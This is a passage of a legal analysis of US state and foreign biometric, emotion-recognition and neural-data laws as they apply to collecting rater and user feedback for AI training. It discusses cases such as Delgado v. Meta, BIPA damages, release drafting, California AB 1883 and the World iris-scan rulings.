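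*Delgado v. Meta Platforms* applies the same test to voices, and the ruling should worry developers. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user from Illinois, alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. It asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Judge Susan Illston, in California, refused in a ruling unsealed in June 2026.

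According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Illston held that it doesn't matter whether Meta used the recordings to identify Delgado, because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. Meta also argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a person supplies a voice sample under their own name. Illston disagreed but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

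Meta then sought permission to appeal before trial. It wanted to ask whether a recording qualifies as a voiceprint just because the company has the technology to convert it into something else that, with other data, could identify the speaker (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). Illston refused permission in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). The case was still continuing in September, when Meta won a separate voiceprint case under California law (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026).

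Both decisions depend on what a company can do, but the Ninth Circuit examined the numbers that Facebook had produced, while Illston also considered what Meta could do with a recording if it used its other data and software. Taken to its limit, her approach would make almost every recording held by a large technology company a voiceprint, and it's hard to see why legislators would then have written "voiceprint" instead of "voice recording". Her concern is still reasonable, since a company that needs only one more processing step to recognise a speaker poses much the same risk as one that has already taken it. No court has yet held Meta liable in this case, and Illston decided only that the facts need a trial.

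### Applying the test to a voice comment, a tone score and a gaze tracker

A recorded voice comment is the riskiest of the three after *Delgado*. A vendor usually stores it under a rater's account number, next to payment details. The vendor can identify the speaker from the account number alone, arguably without using the voice. But if the vendor also has software that verifies raters by voice or groups recordings by speaker, it can probably identify them from the sound too. A small lab that only runs transcription software has a better defence. Deleting the audio after checking the transcript would strengthen that defence, although a court could still ask what the lab was able to do before the deletion.

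A tone-of-voice score, such as "irritation 0.7", can't identify anyone. Thousands of people could get the same score, so it is even less identifying than the age and gender predictions in *Zellmer*. The data behind the score may be more of a problem, because many speech classifiers first convert a voice into a long list of numbers that may also reflect who is speaking. A developer should discard those numbers and keep the score. Computing the score also requires a recording or a live signal, which raises the same question as the voice comment.

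A webcam gaze tracker often finds the eyes by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the face. These landmarks provide facial features and the distances between them, which Facebook's face signatures did not contain, so they look much more like a "scan of face geometry". Under *Zellmer*, the Act would still cover them only if they could identify the rater. A few rough points from a cheap camera may not be enough to do that, but a detailed mesh that follows the face for an hour might be.

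Meta won *Zellmer* because it had evidence, and a developer could produce similar evidence with a simple test of whether software can tell from the landmarks which sessions belong to the same rater. If the software can, the developer should assume that BIPA applies.

The tracker can also run entirely on the rater's computer and send the developer only gaze coordinates. The developer could then argue that it never obtained any landmarks. This design is sensible, but it is not a guaranteed defence while the question *Zellmer* left open about brief processing remains unanswered. Laboratory eye trackers film the eye at close range, and if the image is sharp enough to show the pattern of the iris, a plaintiff could argue that it is an iris scan.

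### The lawsuits over AI and voices

Lawyers suing under the Act have begun to turn from fingerprint scanners to AI software. In May 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The plaintiffs allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train voice models, without giving notice or obtaining a release. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, the complaint against Google names products such as Gemini Live and YouTube's automatic dubbing.

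MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that by early August both companies had asked judges to dismiss the cases. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* summarises Google's argument that the plaintiffs don't identify which of their recordings it used and offer no facts to show that it extracted voiceprints. The second point matters more for AI developers because a model can learn from speech without anyone computing a separate voiceprint for each speaker, and the court may have to decide whether what the model learns counts as one. The allegations were still unproven when Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* reviewed the litigation on 20 October, and the requests for dismissal still appear to be pending.

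Two other suits concern software that transcribes meetings. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, the plaintiff alleges that an AI note-taking tool recorded, analysed and kept meeting participants' voices. Amundsen Davis' *Employers Beware* treats the case as part of a wave of suits about missing notice, consent and retention policies. In early 2026, Illinois residents sued Microsoft in federal court in Seattle, alleging that the transcription feature in Teams, launched in 2021, captures voiceprints without permission. As of April, the court was still expected to rule on dismissal. No final judgment against either company is known.

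These cases largely do not affect the legal position of raters who consent. The narrators' cases concern recordings that companies allegedly took from the internet and other sources, and the meeting cases concern people talking to colleagues. None involves someone who signed a form and was paid to speak. The cases could still matter a great deal to raters' employers, because a ruling on whether model training or transcription creates a voiceprint would determine when employers need a release.

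Older cases come closer to feedback collection. Whole Foods agreed to pay $300,000 to settle a claim by 330 warehouse workers that it had used their voiceprints to verify their identities without permission. That was the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints, according to Meisel, and it came to about $900 per worker before any legal costs. For users, the most relevant case is against Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Illinois allowed Alexa users to sue as a group, made up of Illinois residents for whom Amazon has created a voiceprint since June 2014. A chatbot developer that made voiceprints of its users without a release could face a similar claim.

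### What it costs to skip the release

BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. If a vendor makes voiceprints of 400 raters in Illinois and records each in 30 sessions without ever getting a release, the total depends on whether each rater or each session counts as a violation.

Until 2024, violations might well have been counted by session. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), which concerned fingerprint scans at a restaurant chain, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. Under that rule, the vendor would have committed 12,000 violations. Companies warned of "annihilative liability", a phrase from White Castle's arguments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

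The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The vendor's likely maximum liability for collection falls by a factor of 30.

| Way of counting | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
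| Each session (*Cothron*, before the amendment) | $12 million | $60 million |
| Each rater (since the amendment) | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Each rater, if the vendor also sends the voiceprints to two labs | $1.2 million | $6 million |

The last row reflects the amendment's rule for disclosure, which is separate from its rule for collection and limits people to one recovery for each recipient. On a plain reading, a rater whose voiceprint went to two labs without consent could recover three times from the vendor, once for the collection and once for each disclosure. Each lab could also face a claim for obtaining the voiceprint. A face scan, as another identifier, could double the figures again. It is less clear whether switching from a laptop microphone to a phone app would count as a new method of collection.

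The amendment has no provision on whether it applies to pending lawsuits. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* (April 2026), the Seventh Circuit combined three appeals and held that it does. According to Canter, a privacy lawyer, the court reasoned that Illinois courts generally apply changes in remedies to pending cases, and that this amendment changed only what plaintiffs can recover, not what companies have to do. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's view of state law, so the question may not be settled for older cases. It doesn't affect a vendor that starts recording today, because the amendment clearly applies to new violations.

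The Act provides that a winning plaintiff "may" recover these amounts, and DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that judges have discretion over the award. But the company may also have to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, and a court can order it to stop using the data, which could cost a developer in the middle of training a model more than the damages.

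A vendor can also be sued over old projects. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023) that people have five years to sue. DLA Piper reports that the Seventh Circuit now treats *Cothron* as a decision about when claims arise for such deadlines. If so, every new session may restart the five-year period, even though it no longer adds to the damages.

### What to put in a release for raters

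A release has to be specific. Maatman and Zmick, in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*, describe a 2023 ruling that took a strict view of the notice companies must give before they collect biometric data. A vague reference to improving services is as risky here as under the GDPR. A good release contains:

- the name of every company that will collect or receive the data, including the lab if a vendor runs the project
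- what the equipment records, and a plain statement that software may create a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry from it
- the specific purpose, such as training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer
- how long the companies will collect, store and use the data, with a date by which they will destroy them
- separate consent to each disclosure, naming the recipient and the reason
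- the rater's signature and the date, which must be earlier than the first recording

For the Dublin lab's spoken comments, moved to Chicago, the central paragraph could look like this:

> Acme Data and Example AI will record your voice when you explain your choices. Software may use these recordings to create a voiceprint, which can identify you. We will use the recordings and any voiceprint only to check your identity and to train a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Acme Data will share them with Example AI for that purpose. Both companies will destroy them by 30 June 2028, or earlier if we no longer need them for these purposes or if three years have passed since your last task.

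The form should not ask permission to sell the voiceprints, because selling them is illegal even with signed consent. If the vendor doesn't verify raters by voice, the form should leave out the words about checking identity. The companies also have to publish a retention policy that matches the date on the form, and then delete the data. They should keep the signed forms until the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

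Choosing another state's law in the contract is not a substitute for complying with BIPA. DLA Piper's *Illinois Law Trumps Meta's California Choice-of-Law Provision in BIPA Class Action* (2026) reports that in *Hartman v. Meta*, a federal court in Illinois refused to let a California choice-of-law clause displace BIPA. Some projects exclude Illinois residents instead.

A carefully worded release can also become evidence against a company that doesn't use it consistently. At an earlier stage of *Delgado*, the court relied partly on Meta's own privacy notice, in which Meta told users that it might use voice recordings to identify them. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision* adds that a patent on identifying users by voiceprint also counted against Meta. If a vendor tells 399 raters about voiceprints but forgets the 400th, that rater can use the release as evidence. The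 recording software should therefore stay locked until the system has a signed release on file, and raters should work alone or use a headset that doesn't pick up the rest of the room.

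## How other US states treat biometric, emotional and brain data

Outside Illinois, state officials do most of the enforcement, and the same project can face completely different rules in different states. Texas gives developers the most freedom, because it exempts much AI training from its biometric law. From 1 January 2027, California will have the strictest protections for raters, because employers there will no longer be allowed to use AI to infer employees' emotions. Washington mainly protects users, and its health data law covers many ordinary voice recordings.

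### Texas exempts training, but perhaps not the recording session

The Texas biometric law, section 503.001 of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, protects almost the same identifiers as Illinois's BIPA, including voiceprints and records of face geometry. A company that captures such an identifier for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get consent, but the consent doesn't have to be written. The company must destroy the identifier within a year after the purpose of collecting it ends.

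The disclosure rule is stricter than BIPA's. A company may pass on an identifier only in four situations, such as completing a financial transaction or answering a warrant. A rater's general consent isn't one of them, so unless an exemption applies, a vendor can't give a lab voiceprints even if every rater agrees.

Only the state attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric privacy law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Recording Law's *Texas Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the law as largely dormant until 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton began suing large technology companies. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over face recognition, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, in a settlement that also covered location tracking and private browsing.

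Texas's 2025 AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, narrowed the state's biometric law from 1 January 2026. The biometric law no longer applies to the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric identifiers involved in developing AI, unless someone uses the system to single out a particular person. A reward model that scores answers doesn't identify anyone, so training it on voiceprints seems to be exempt. A system that verifies raters by voice isn't exempt, because it identifies particular people.

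The exemption doesn't mention capture, which triggers the duty to inform people and get their consent. It seems better to read the exemption as not covering capture, because the Texas law uses "capture" as a separate term throughout. H.B. 149 also added a rule that a photo's presence online doesn't amount to consent unless the person in it made it public. That rule would have much less effect if developers could capture faces for training without consent, although it would still restrict companies that scrape faces to identify people. A developer could still argue that "processing" includes capture, as it does under the GDPR. But a vendor can easily follow the narrower reading, since raters already sign up for tasks and can consent at the same time.

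It is also unclear whether "processing" includes a vendor's sale of voiceprints to a lab for training. If it does, Texas permits a sale that Illinois bans outright. A company loses the exemption if it captures an identifier for AI training and later uses it for another commercial purpose. The rules on possession and destruction then apply, as do the penalties. A vendor that wants both training data and a voice login should therefore keep the two sets of data separate.

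H.B. 149 doesn't ban emotion recognition. But a breach of the state's biometric law also breaches H.B. 149's section on biometric data, which could add a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure. It's uncertain whether this applies to private companies, because the rest of the section restricts only government bodies. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing under H.B. 149. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) points out that the state's general privacy act also covers biometric data and overlaps with the biometric law, so developers who collect data from users have to check that act too.

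### Washington treats a voice recording as health data

Washington's 2017 biometric law is fairly narrow. It applies to companies that enrol people's identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Although its name refers to health, the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) matters much more for human feedback.

Washington's Act protects information that identifies someone's physical or mental health status, which it defines to include biometric data. Biometric data includes face images and voice recordings "from which an identifier template can be extracted", as well as typing rhythms that contain identifying information. The data must identify the person, alone or in combination with other data. A recording stored under a user's account would usually meet that test, even if nobody has made a voiceprint from it. Courts applying BIPA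 still disagree about whether a recording is covered before a voiceprint is made, but Washington's legislators largely settled the question in the text of the Act.

The Act also covers pulse readings, because it lists vital signs and measurements of bodily functions. It includes health inferences that software draws from other data, such as that a person seems depressed. An inference that the person preferred the second answer probably wouldn't count.

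A voice chatbot may process a user's speech without separate consent to the extent necessary to answer, because the user asked for that service. Training a reward model on the recording goes beyond answering, so it requires opt-in consent for that purpose. Accepting general terms of use isn't enough, and sharing the recording with another company requires a second consent. Users can withdraw consent and have their data deleted, even from backups. The developer must then pass the deletion request to everyone it shared the data with.

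The Act protects Washington residents and anyone else whose health data a company collects in the state. Its definition of "collect" includes processing data in any manner, so a developer who analyses an Ohio user's voice in Seattle may owe that user the same duties it owes Washington residents.

Raters have much less protection, because the Act excludes people "acting in an employment context", such as an employee who records spoken comments. A self-employed platform worker could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to them, but they would also have to show that they were acting only in an individual or household context, which is hard for someone doing paid work. The Act also excludes data used in public-interest research if an ethics board supervises the research and it is public or peer-reviewed. This exclusion could cover a university's webcam study but not a company's weekly training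 run.

Users can sue through the state's consumer protection act. Unlike BIPA, that act requires them to prove an injury to their business or property, and it sets no minimum payment per violation. A user whose voice was used to train a reward model may find it hard to identify any financial loss, so large class actions are less likely than in Illinois.

### Colorado lets raters refuse, unless recording is the job

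Colorado's privacy act has included biometric rules since 1 July 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024) defines a biometric identifier as a measurement of someone's body or behaviour that "can be processed" to identify them uniquely. A detailed map of a rater's face could therefore count even if a gaze tracker uses it only to find the eyes. The rules apply to companies of any size.

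The bill also defines "biometric data" as identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. The exclusion for photographs, voice recordings and the data generated from them applies only to this term. A company has to tell users about any identifier it collects, but the explicit consent rule refers to biometric data. A developer would be unwise to design a product that relies on this gap in the drafting.

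The provision on employers matters most for raters. Colorado's privacy act normally excludes workers, but Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, explains that the amendment partly overrides this exclusion. It defines "employee" to include contractors and subcontractors. Employers may make consent a condition of the job for only a few purposes, including secure access, recording working hours and workplace safety. For other uses, including training AI, they need consent and may not punish anyone who refuses. Illinois, by contrast, lets employers make a release a condition of employment.

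However, the bill provides that none of this restricts uses that match an employee's reasonable expectations "based on the employee's job description or role". A vendor could advertise for people to "record spoken feedback for AI training" and argue that no separate consent is needed. If courts accept that argument for every use an employer writes into a job description, the right to refuse will mean very little. It would be more sensible to limit the exception to uses that a person in the role would expect. Someone hired to explain choices aloud expects to be recorded, but may not expect the vendor to make a voiceprint or a map of their face.

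Colorado bars companies from selling biometric identifiers. They may buy them only from the person they belong to, with that person's consent, and not as part of providing a product or service. A lab could pay someone directly for a voiceprint but couldn't buy it from a vendor. These trading rules refer to "consumers", so it is unclear whether they protect raters. Inside Privacy's *Colorado Privacy Act Amended to Include Biometric Data Provisions* notes that individuals can't sue.

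### California bans emotion recognition on employees

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, protects workers as well as customers. It classifies biometric information used to identify someone as sensitive, and people can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information to certain necessary purposes, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because this is an opt-out, collection can begin before the person has agreed.

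Since January 2026, regulations under the act have also required a company to assess the risks before it uses personal information to train emotion-recognition technology, or uses software to infer workers' preferences from systematic observation. Webcam tracking of raters would probably require an assessment even if nobody labels an emotion. The separate rules on automated decisions cover important decisions about people, such as hiring and pay, so they don't apply to a score used only to train a chatbot.

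The stricter rule is Assembly Bill 1883, one of four laws on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an "emotional state", or to collect neural data, with no exception for consent.

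California's AB 1883 is broader than the EU's ban in one respect, because it isn't limited to biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool can include any system that collects employees' communications, activities or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. Software that scans raters' typed comments for frustration could therefore break California's law, although the AI Act would allow it. Predicting which answer a rater prefers is easier to defend in California than in the EU, since AB 1883 mentions only emotional states and no regulator has extended it to intentions. A court could still decide that liking an answer is an emotional state.

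A lab can't avoid the law by hiring workers through a vendor, because "employer" includes companies that use labour contractors. Whether platform workers count is less certain. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), protected "workers", and legislators narrowed this to "employees". But the law defines "employ" to mean "engage, suffer, or permit to work", a broad phrase that California courts have used to treat many nominal contractors as employees.

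The bill allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but the sentence is so badly worded that it might permit even emotion recognition. However, "safety" here most naturally means the safety of people, not of AI models, as it does under the AI Act.

The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026), the total depends on whether violations are counted per employee, use or incident. For a vendor that scores the emotions of 400 raters in 30 sessions each, the maximum would be $200,000 if each rater counts as one violation and $6 million if each session does.

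The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Whether employees can also sue is open to dispute. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed the private right to sue, but the final text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. A court may well treat those words as left over from an earlier draft, but a vendor shouldn't rely on that.

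Senate Bill 947, signed on the same day, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A vendor that uses gaze or mouse data to find careless raters would need a human to check the evidence before dismissing an employee.

### Brain data has its own laws

Neural data laws cover signals from the nervous system, such as EEG. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) reports five state laws: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it at the time.

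The definitions differ in ways that matter for feedback:

- **California** covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not data inferred from non-neural sources, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains. EEG counts. A webcam's estimate of someone's attention doesn't.
- **Connecticut** covers only the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord, according to Spivack and Victory (2025), in *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*. Skin conductance, which depends on nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, is probably not neural data there, though it might be in California.
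- **Colorado** includes the peripheral nervous system, but protects neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. An EEG signal that merely marks an answer as wrong would usually fall outside the law.
- **Montana** added neural data to its genetic privacy law in October 2025 and requires express consent.

The robot-arm experiment that used brain responses as a reward would therefore need consent from ordinary users in Connecticut but might not be covered by Colorado's neural data rules at all. For raters, California's ban matters more than any of these laws. From January 2027, a lab that runs an AI classifier on employees' EEG will violate that ban, whatever the classifier predicts.

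Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that most neural data bills proposed in 2026 relied on attorneys general for enforcement, but that bills in Illinois and Vermont would have let individuals sue. Private lawsuits could change a developer's legal risk, so a developer who records EEG in Vermont should check whether the final law kept that right. In Illinois, such a bill would cover brain signals, which BIPA leaves out.

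### The state laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Who can sue | Maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas biometric law | Capturing a voiceprint, face scan or other listed identifier | Inform the person and get consent | Attorney general | $25,000 |
| Washington biometric law | Enrolling an identifier in a database | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use | Attorney general | $7,500 |
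| Washington My Health My Data Act | Collecting users' health data, including many voice recordings | Get opt-in consent | Attorney general and individuals | $7,500 to the state; individuals recover proven losses, which a court can increase |
| Colorado biometric rules | Collecting measurements that can identify someone | Give notice, get consent for many uses, don't sell | Attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 |
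| California Consumer Privacy Act | Using sensitive data, including neural data | Give notice and honour requests to limit use | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals only after some data breaches | About $2,700, or $8,000 if intentional |
| California AB 1883, from 2027 | Using AI to infer employees' emotions or collect their neural data | Don't do it | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors; possibly employees | $500 |
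| Colorado neural data law | Using neural data for identification | Get consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 |
| Connecticut neural data law | Measuring the central nervous system | Get consent | Attorney general | $5,000 |
| Montana neural data law | Collecting neural data | Get express consent | Attorney general | $2,500 |

### Could Congress override these laws?

The most direct threat to state biometric laws is the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that Representative John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026. It would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions (IAPP, *SECURE Data Act*) and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Bateman (2026), a privacy lawyer, concludes that it would override BIPA, California's privacy act and the My Health My Data Act. The end of private lawsuits under BIPA would probably matter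 more to AI developers than any of the bill's new duties.

That outcome isn't certain even if the bill passes. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act* argues that courts might leave state biometric laws in force, because the bill doesn't deal with biometric privacy in detail and lacks the usual statement that Congress intends to replace state rules. The bill also exempts employment data, according to Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, so a court would have to decide whether raters keep their state rights or lose them without gaining federal ones. AB 1883 has a better chance of surviving because it is a labour law about employees.

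Federal proposals on AI itself would probably affect these laws less. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". BIPA applies to a fingerprint clock as much as to a reward model, so it is hard to describe as targeting AI development. AB 1883 restricts employers' use of AI rather than its development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Its effect on feedback collection would depend on how it defines those laws.

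President Trump ordered federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to review state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Several State AI Laws Set to Go Into Effect in 2026* (2026), but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress has not passed any of these proposals. ITIF, a think tank that favours a single federal standard, accepts in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) that any federal privacy bill faces "an uphill battle". If Congress doesn't pass the SECURE Data Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

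## Laws where much data work is done, and whether moving there escapes EU and US law

A developer that hires raters abroad usually escapes US state biometric laws and the EU's Platform Work Directive. It still has to follow the GDPR if it is in the EU, and it may still have to follow the AI Act. It also has to follow the law of the raters' own country. Kenya, the Philippines, India, Brazil and China all have data protection laws, and in 2025 authorities in three of them ruled against a company that had paid people to have their eyes scanned. The bigger difference from Europe is in enforcement, since some of these countries have very low maximum fines and the main duties in India's law are not yet in force.

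### Kenya is stricter than the GDPR in places

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its examples include retinal scanning and voice recognition. The definition doesn't require the data to identify anyone, and all biometric data count as sensitive. The facial measurements behind a satisfaction score are therefore probably sensitive in Kenya, though usually not under the GDPR. If a lab moves webcam scoring from Dublin to Nairobi, the same data may be more strictly protected there. A voice recording that no software has measured probably isn't biometric data yet.

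The Act applies to a company with no office in Kenya if it processes data about people located there. Such a company may have to register with the data protection commissioner. If its plans carry a high risk, it must submit an impact assessment 60 days before processing starts. It also generally needs express consent to use personal data commercially.

Kenya's export rule is likely to cause foreign labs the most trouble. Under section 49, a company may process sensitive data outside Kenya only with the person's consent and with confirmation that appropriate safeguards exist. A lab in California that wants measurements of Kenyan raters' faces therefore needs their consent, even if it would prefer to rely on a contract.

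Consent may not be enough either, because section 45 doesn't list it among the permitted grounds for processing sensitive data. The omission looks like poor drafting, but a careful vendor would still want a ground that section 45 does list. However, Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* let a company rely on only one legal basis at a time, which it must establish before processing begins.

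Kenya exempts personal data processed "only for research purposes", provided the results don't identify anyone. As with the EU's research rules, a university's webcam study could qualify, but a lab improving a commercial product would struggle to qualify.

### Outsourcing exemptions don't cover local raters

The Philippines and India have large outsourcing industries, and both exempt some foreign data from their privacy laws so that local companies can process it for clients abroad. A developer could easily mistake these for exemptions that cover all outsourced work, including rating.

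The Philippine exemption is in section 4(g) of the Data Privacy Act of 2012. National Privacy Commission's *Advisory Opinion No. 2024-019* (2024) applied it to a Philippine company that handled mutual fund transactions for a bank whose customers lived in the United States. The Commission, which is the country's data protection regulator, set three conditions:

- The data come from residents of a foreign country.
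- Whoever collected them followed that country's law.
- The processing takes place in the Philippines.

The bank's customer records met all three, but the company still had to keep the data secure and limit processing to what the task required. A company that claims the exemption must also prove what the foreign law is, or the regulator will presume that Philippine law applies.

A recording of a Filipino rater's voice does not meet the first condition, because the rater lives in the Philippines. One rating task can therefore fall under two sets of rules. If a worker in Manila listens to an American user's conversation with a chatbot and explains aloud which answer was better, the exemption can cover the American's recording but not the worker's.

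India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 makes a similar distinction. Section 17(1)(d) lifts most duties when a company in India processes data under a contract with someone abroad, but only if the data concern people outside India. Raters in Bengaluru remain covered, even if their employer's only client is in San Francisco. The Act has no special category for biometric data, so a face scan gets the same protection as an email address. It lets employers process employees' data "for the purposes of employment" without consent. A vendor may argue that recording raters is such a purpose, but the wording refers to employees, and many raters are contractors.

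For now, Indian raters have less protection than the 2023 Act suggests. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, but the main duties don't apply until May 2027. Until then, companies follow rules from 2011 that require written consent for biometric information. But the government clarified in August 2011 that this requirement doesn't bind a company that handles data under a contract with another company, in India or abroad. A vendor recording raters for a foreign lab could try to rely on that clarification. The 2011 rules also describe biometrics as technologies used for authentication, so they may not cover a gaze or satisfaction score.

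### Brazil and China

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) applies to any data that a company collects in Brazil, wherever the company is. It treats biometric data as sensitive when they are linked to a person. A company can't use legitimate interest as a ground for processing sensitive data, so a vendor that wants to measure raters' faces or voices will usually need their specific consent.

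China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also treats biometric identifiers as sensitive. A company that relies on consent must ask for it separately from its general terms. A company that sends sensitive data abroad generally needs an official standard contract or a certificate if the data covers fewer than 10,000 people in a year, and a government security assessment if it covers 10,000 or more.

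China's face recognition rules, in force since June 2025, exempt companies that process faces in China to develop the technology or train its algorithms, similar to the Texas exemption for AI training. But the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law still applies to the same data, so a developer would need a lawful ground to record raters.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in 2024 under which developers of ordinary chatbots should let users opt out of training on what they type. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a stricter rule for companion-style AI. The draft would bar providers from training models on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. A developer should check the adopted wording before launching such a product, because a consent rule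 for every conversation would cover ordinary complaints such as "that answer was useless", whereas a rule limited to sensitive information would leave most of them available for training.

### Three rulings on paying people for their irises

Consent matters in all these countries, so a vendor needs to know whether paying people invalidates their consent. The best evidence comes from rulings on World (formerly Worldcoin), a project of Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. World scans people's irises to confirm that they are human, and in many countries it gave them cryptocurrency for taking part.

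#### Kenya

Kenya's data protection commissioner discovered in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity was collecting sensitive data without registration. In June the commissioner told the company to restrict its processing, but in September its lawyers replied that it would continue. The scans went on into 2023, when the authorities suspended them and five civil society groups went to court.

Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled for the groups on 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). She reasoned that the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who didn't know their rights, and described them as an attempt to get round the spirit of data protection law by luring poor and desperate Kenyans. The consent was also flawed because World's disclosures were vague, a single consent covered many kinds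 of processing, and Orb operators had sometimes installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. World had also not carried out a proper impact assessment, and had sent the data abroad without showing that they would be safe there.

The court quashed World's decision to collect the data and ordered the companies to delete the data within seven days. It also prohibited further collection without an adequate impact assessment or with consent induced by the cryptocurrency. The order therefore doesn't ban iris scanning in Kenya altogether. Nation reports that the data were on servers in Germany and that Kenyan officials travelled there to oversee their deletion. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator publicly confirmed on 20 January 2026 that the deletion was complete. No appeal is known.

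#### Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended payments for iris scans but not the scans themselves. Its *Voto 19*, a written vote from a later stage of the case, recounts that the order of 23 January 2025 covered payment, in cryptocurrency or any other form, for any World ID created by scanning an iris in Brazil. The company appealed four days later, which put the order on hold.

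The authority's board rejected the appeal in February because it reasoned that payment undermined free consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority issued a ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation*. World then changed its technical design and legal basis, hoping to start paying people again, as Digital Policy Alert's *Tools for Humanity appealed ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation grants* describes. The authority refused to allow this in March, and its board upheld the ban again on 6 August. Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order* reports that the board was also concerned about how little people learned about the processing.

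#### The Philippines

*NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (Ronda, 2025) reports that Tools for Humanity offered people in the Philippines between 2,000 pesos and $100 worth of cryptocurrency at 31 locations. Even the lower amount was nearly three days' pay at Manila's minimum wage. One user stated under oath that they signed up only for the money. On 23 September 2025, the National Privacy Commission ordered the company to stop collecting biometrics. Fox Rothschild (2025) quotes the commission's reasoning that consent compromised by the lure of payment "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice".

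The Commission also objected to how World informed people and to the scans themselves. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* reports that users received a 29-page privacy notice right before the scan. World claimed to delete images from the Orb within seconds but offered no technical proof, and one of its consent forms mentioned keeping image data for up to ten years. The Commission considered iris scans excessive because World could have confirmed that people were human in less intrusive ways, such as noting that they had come in person.

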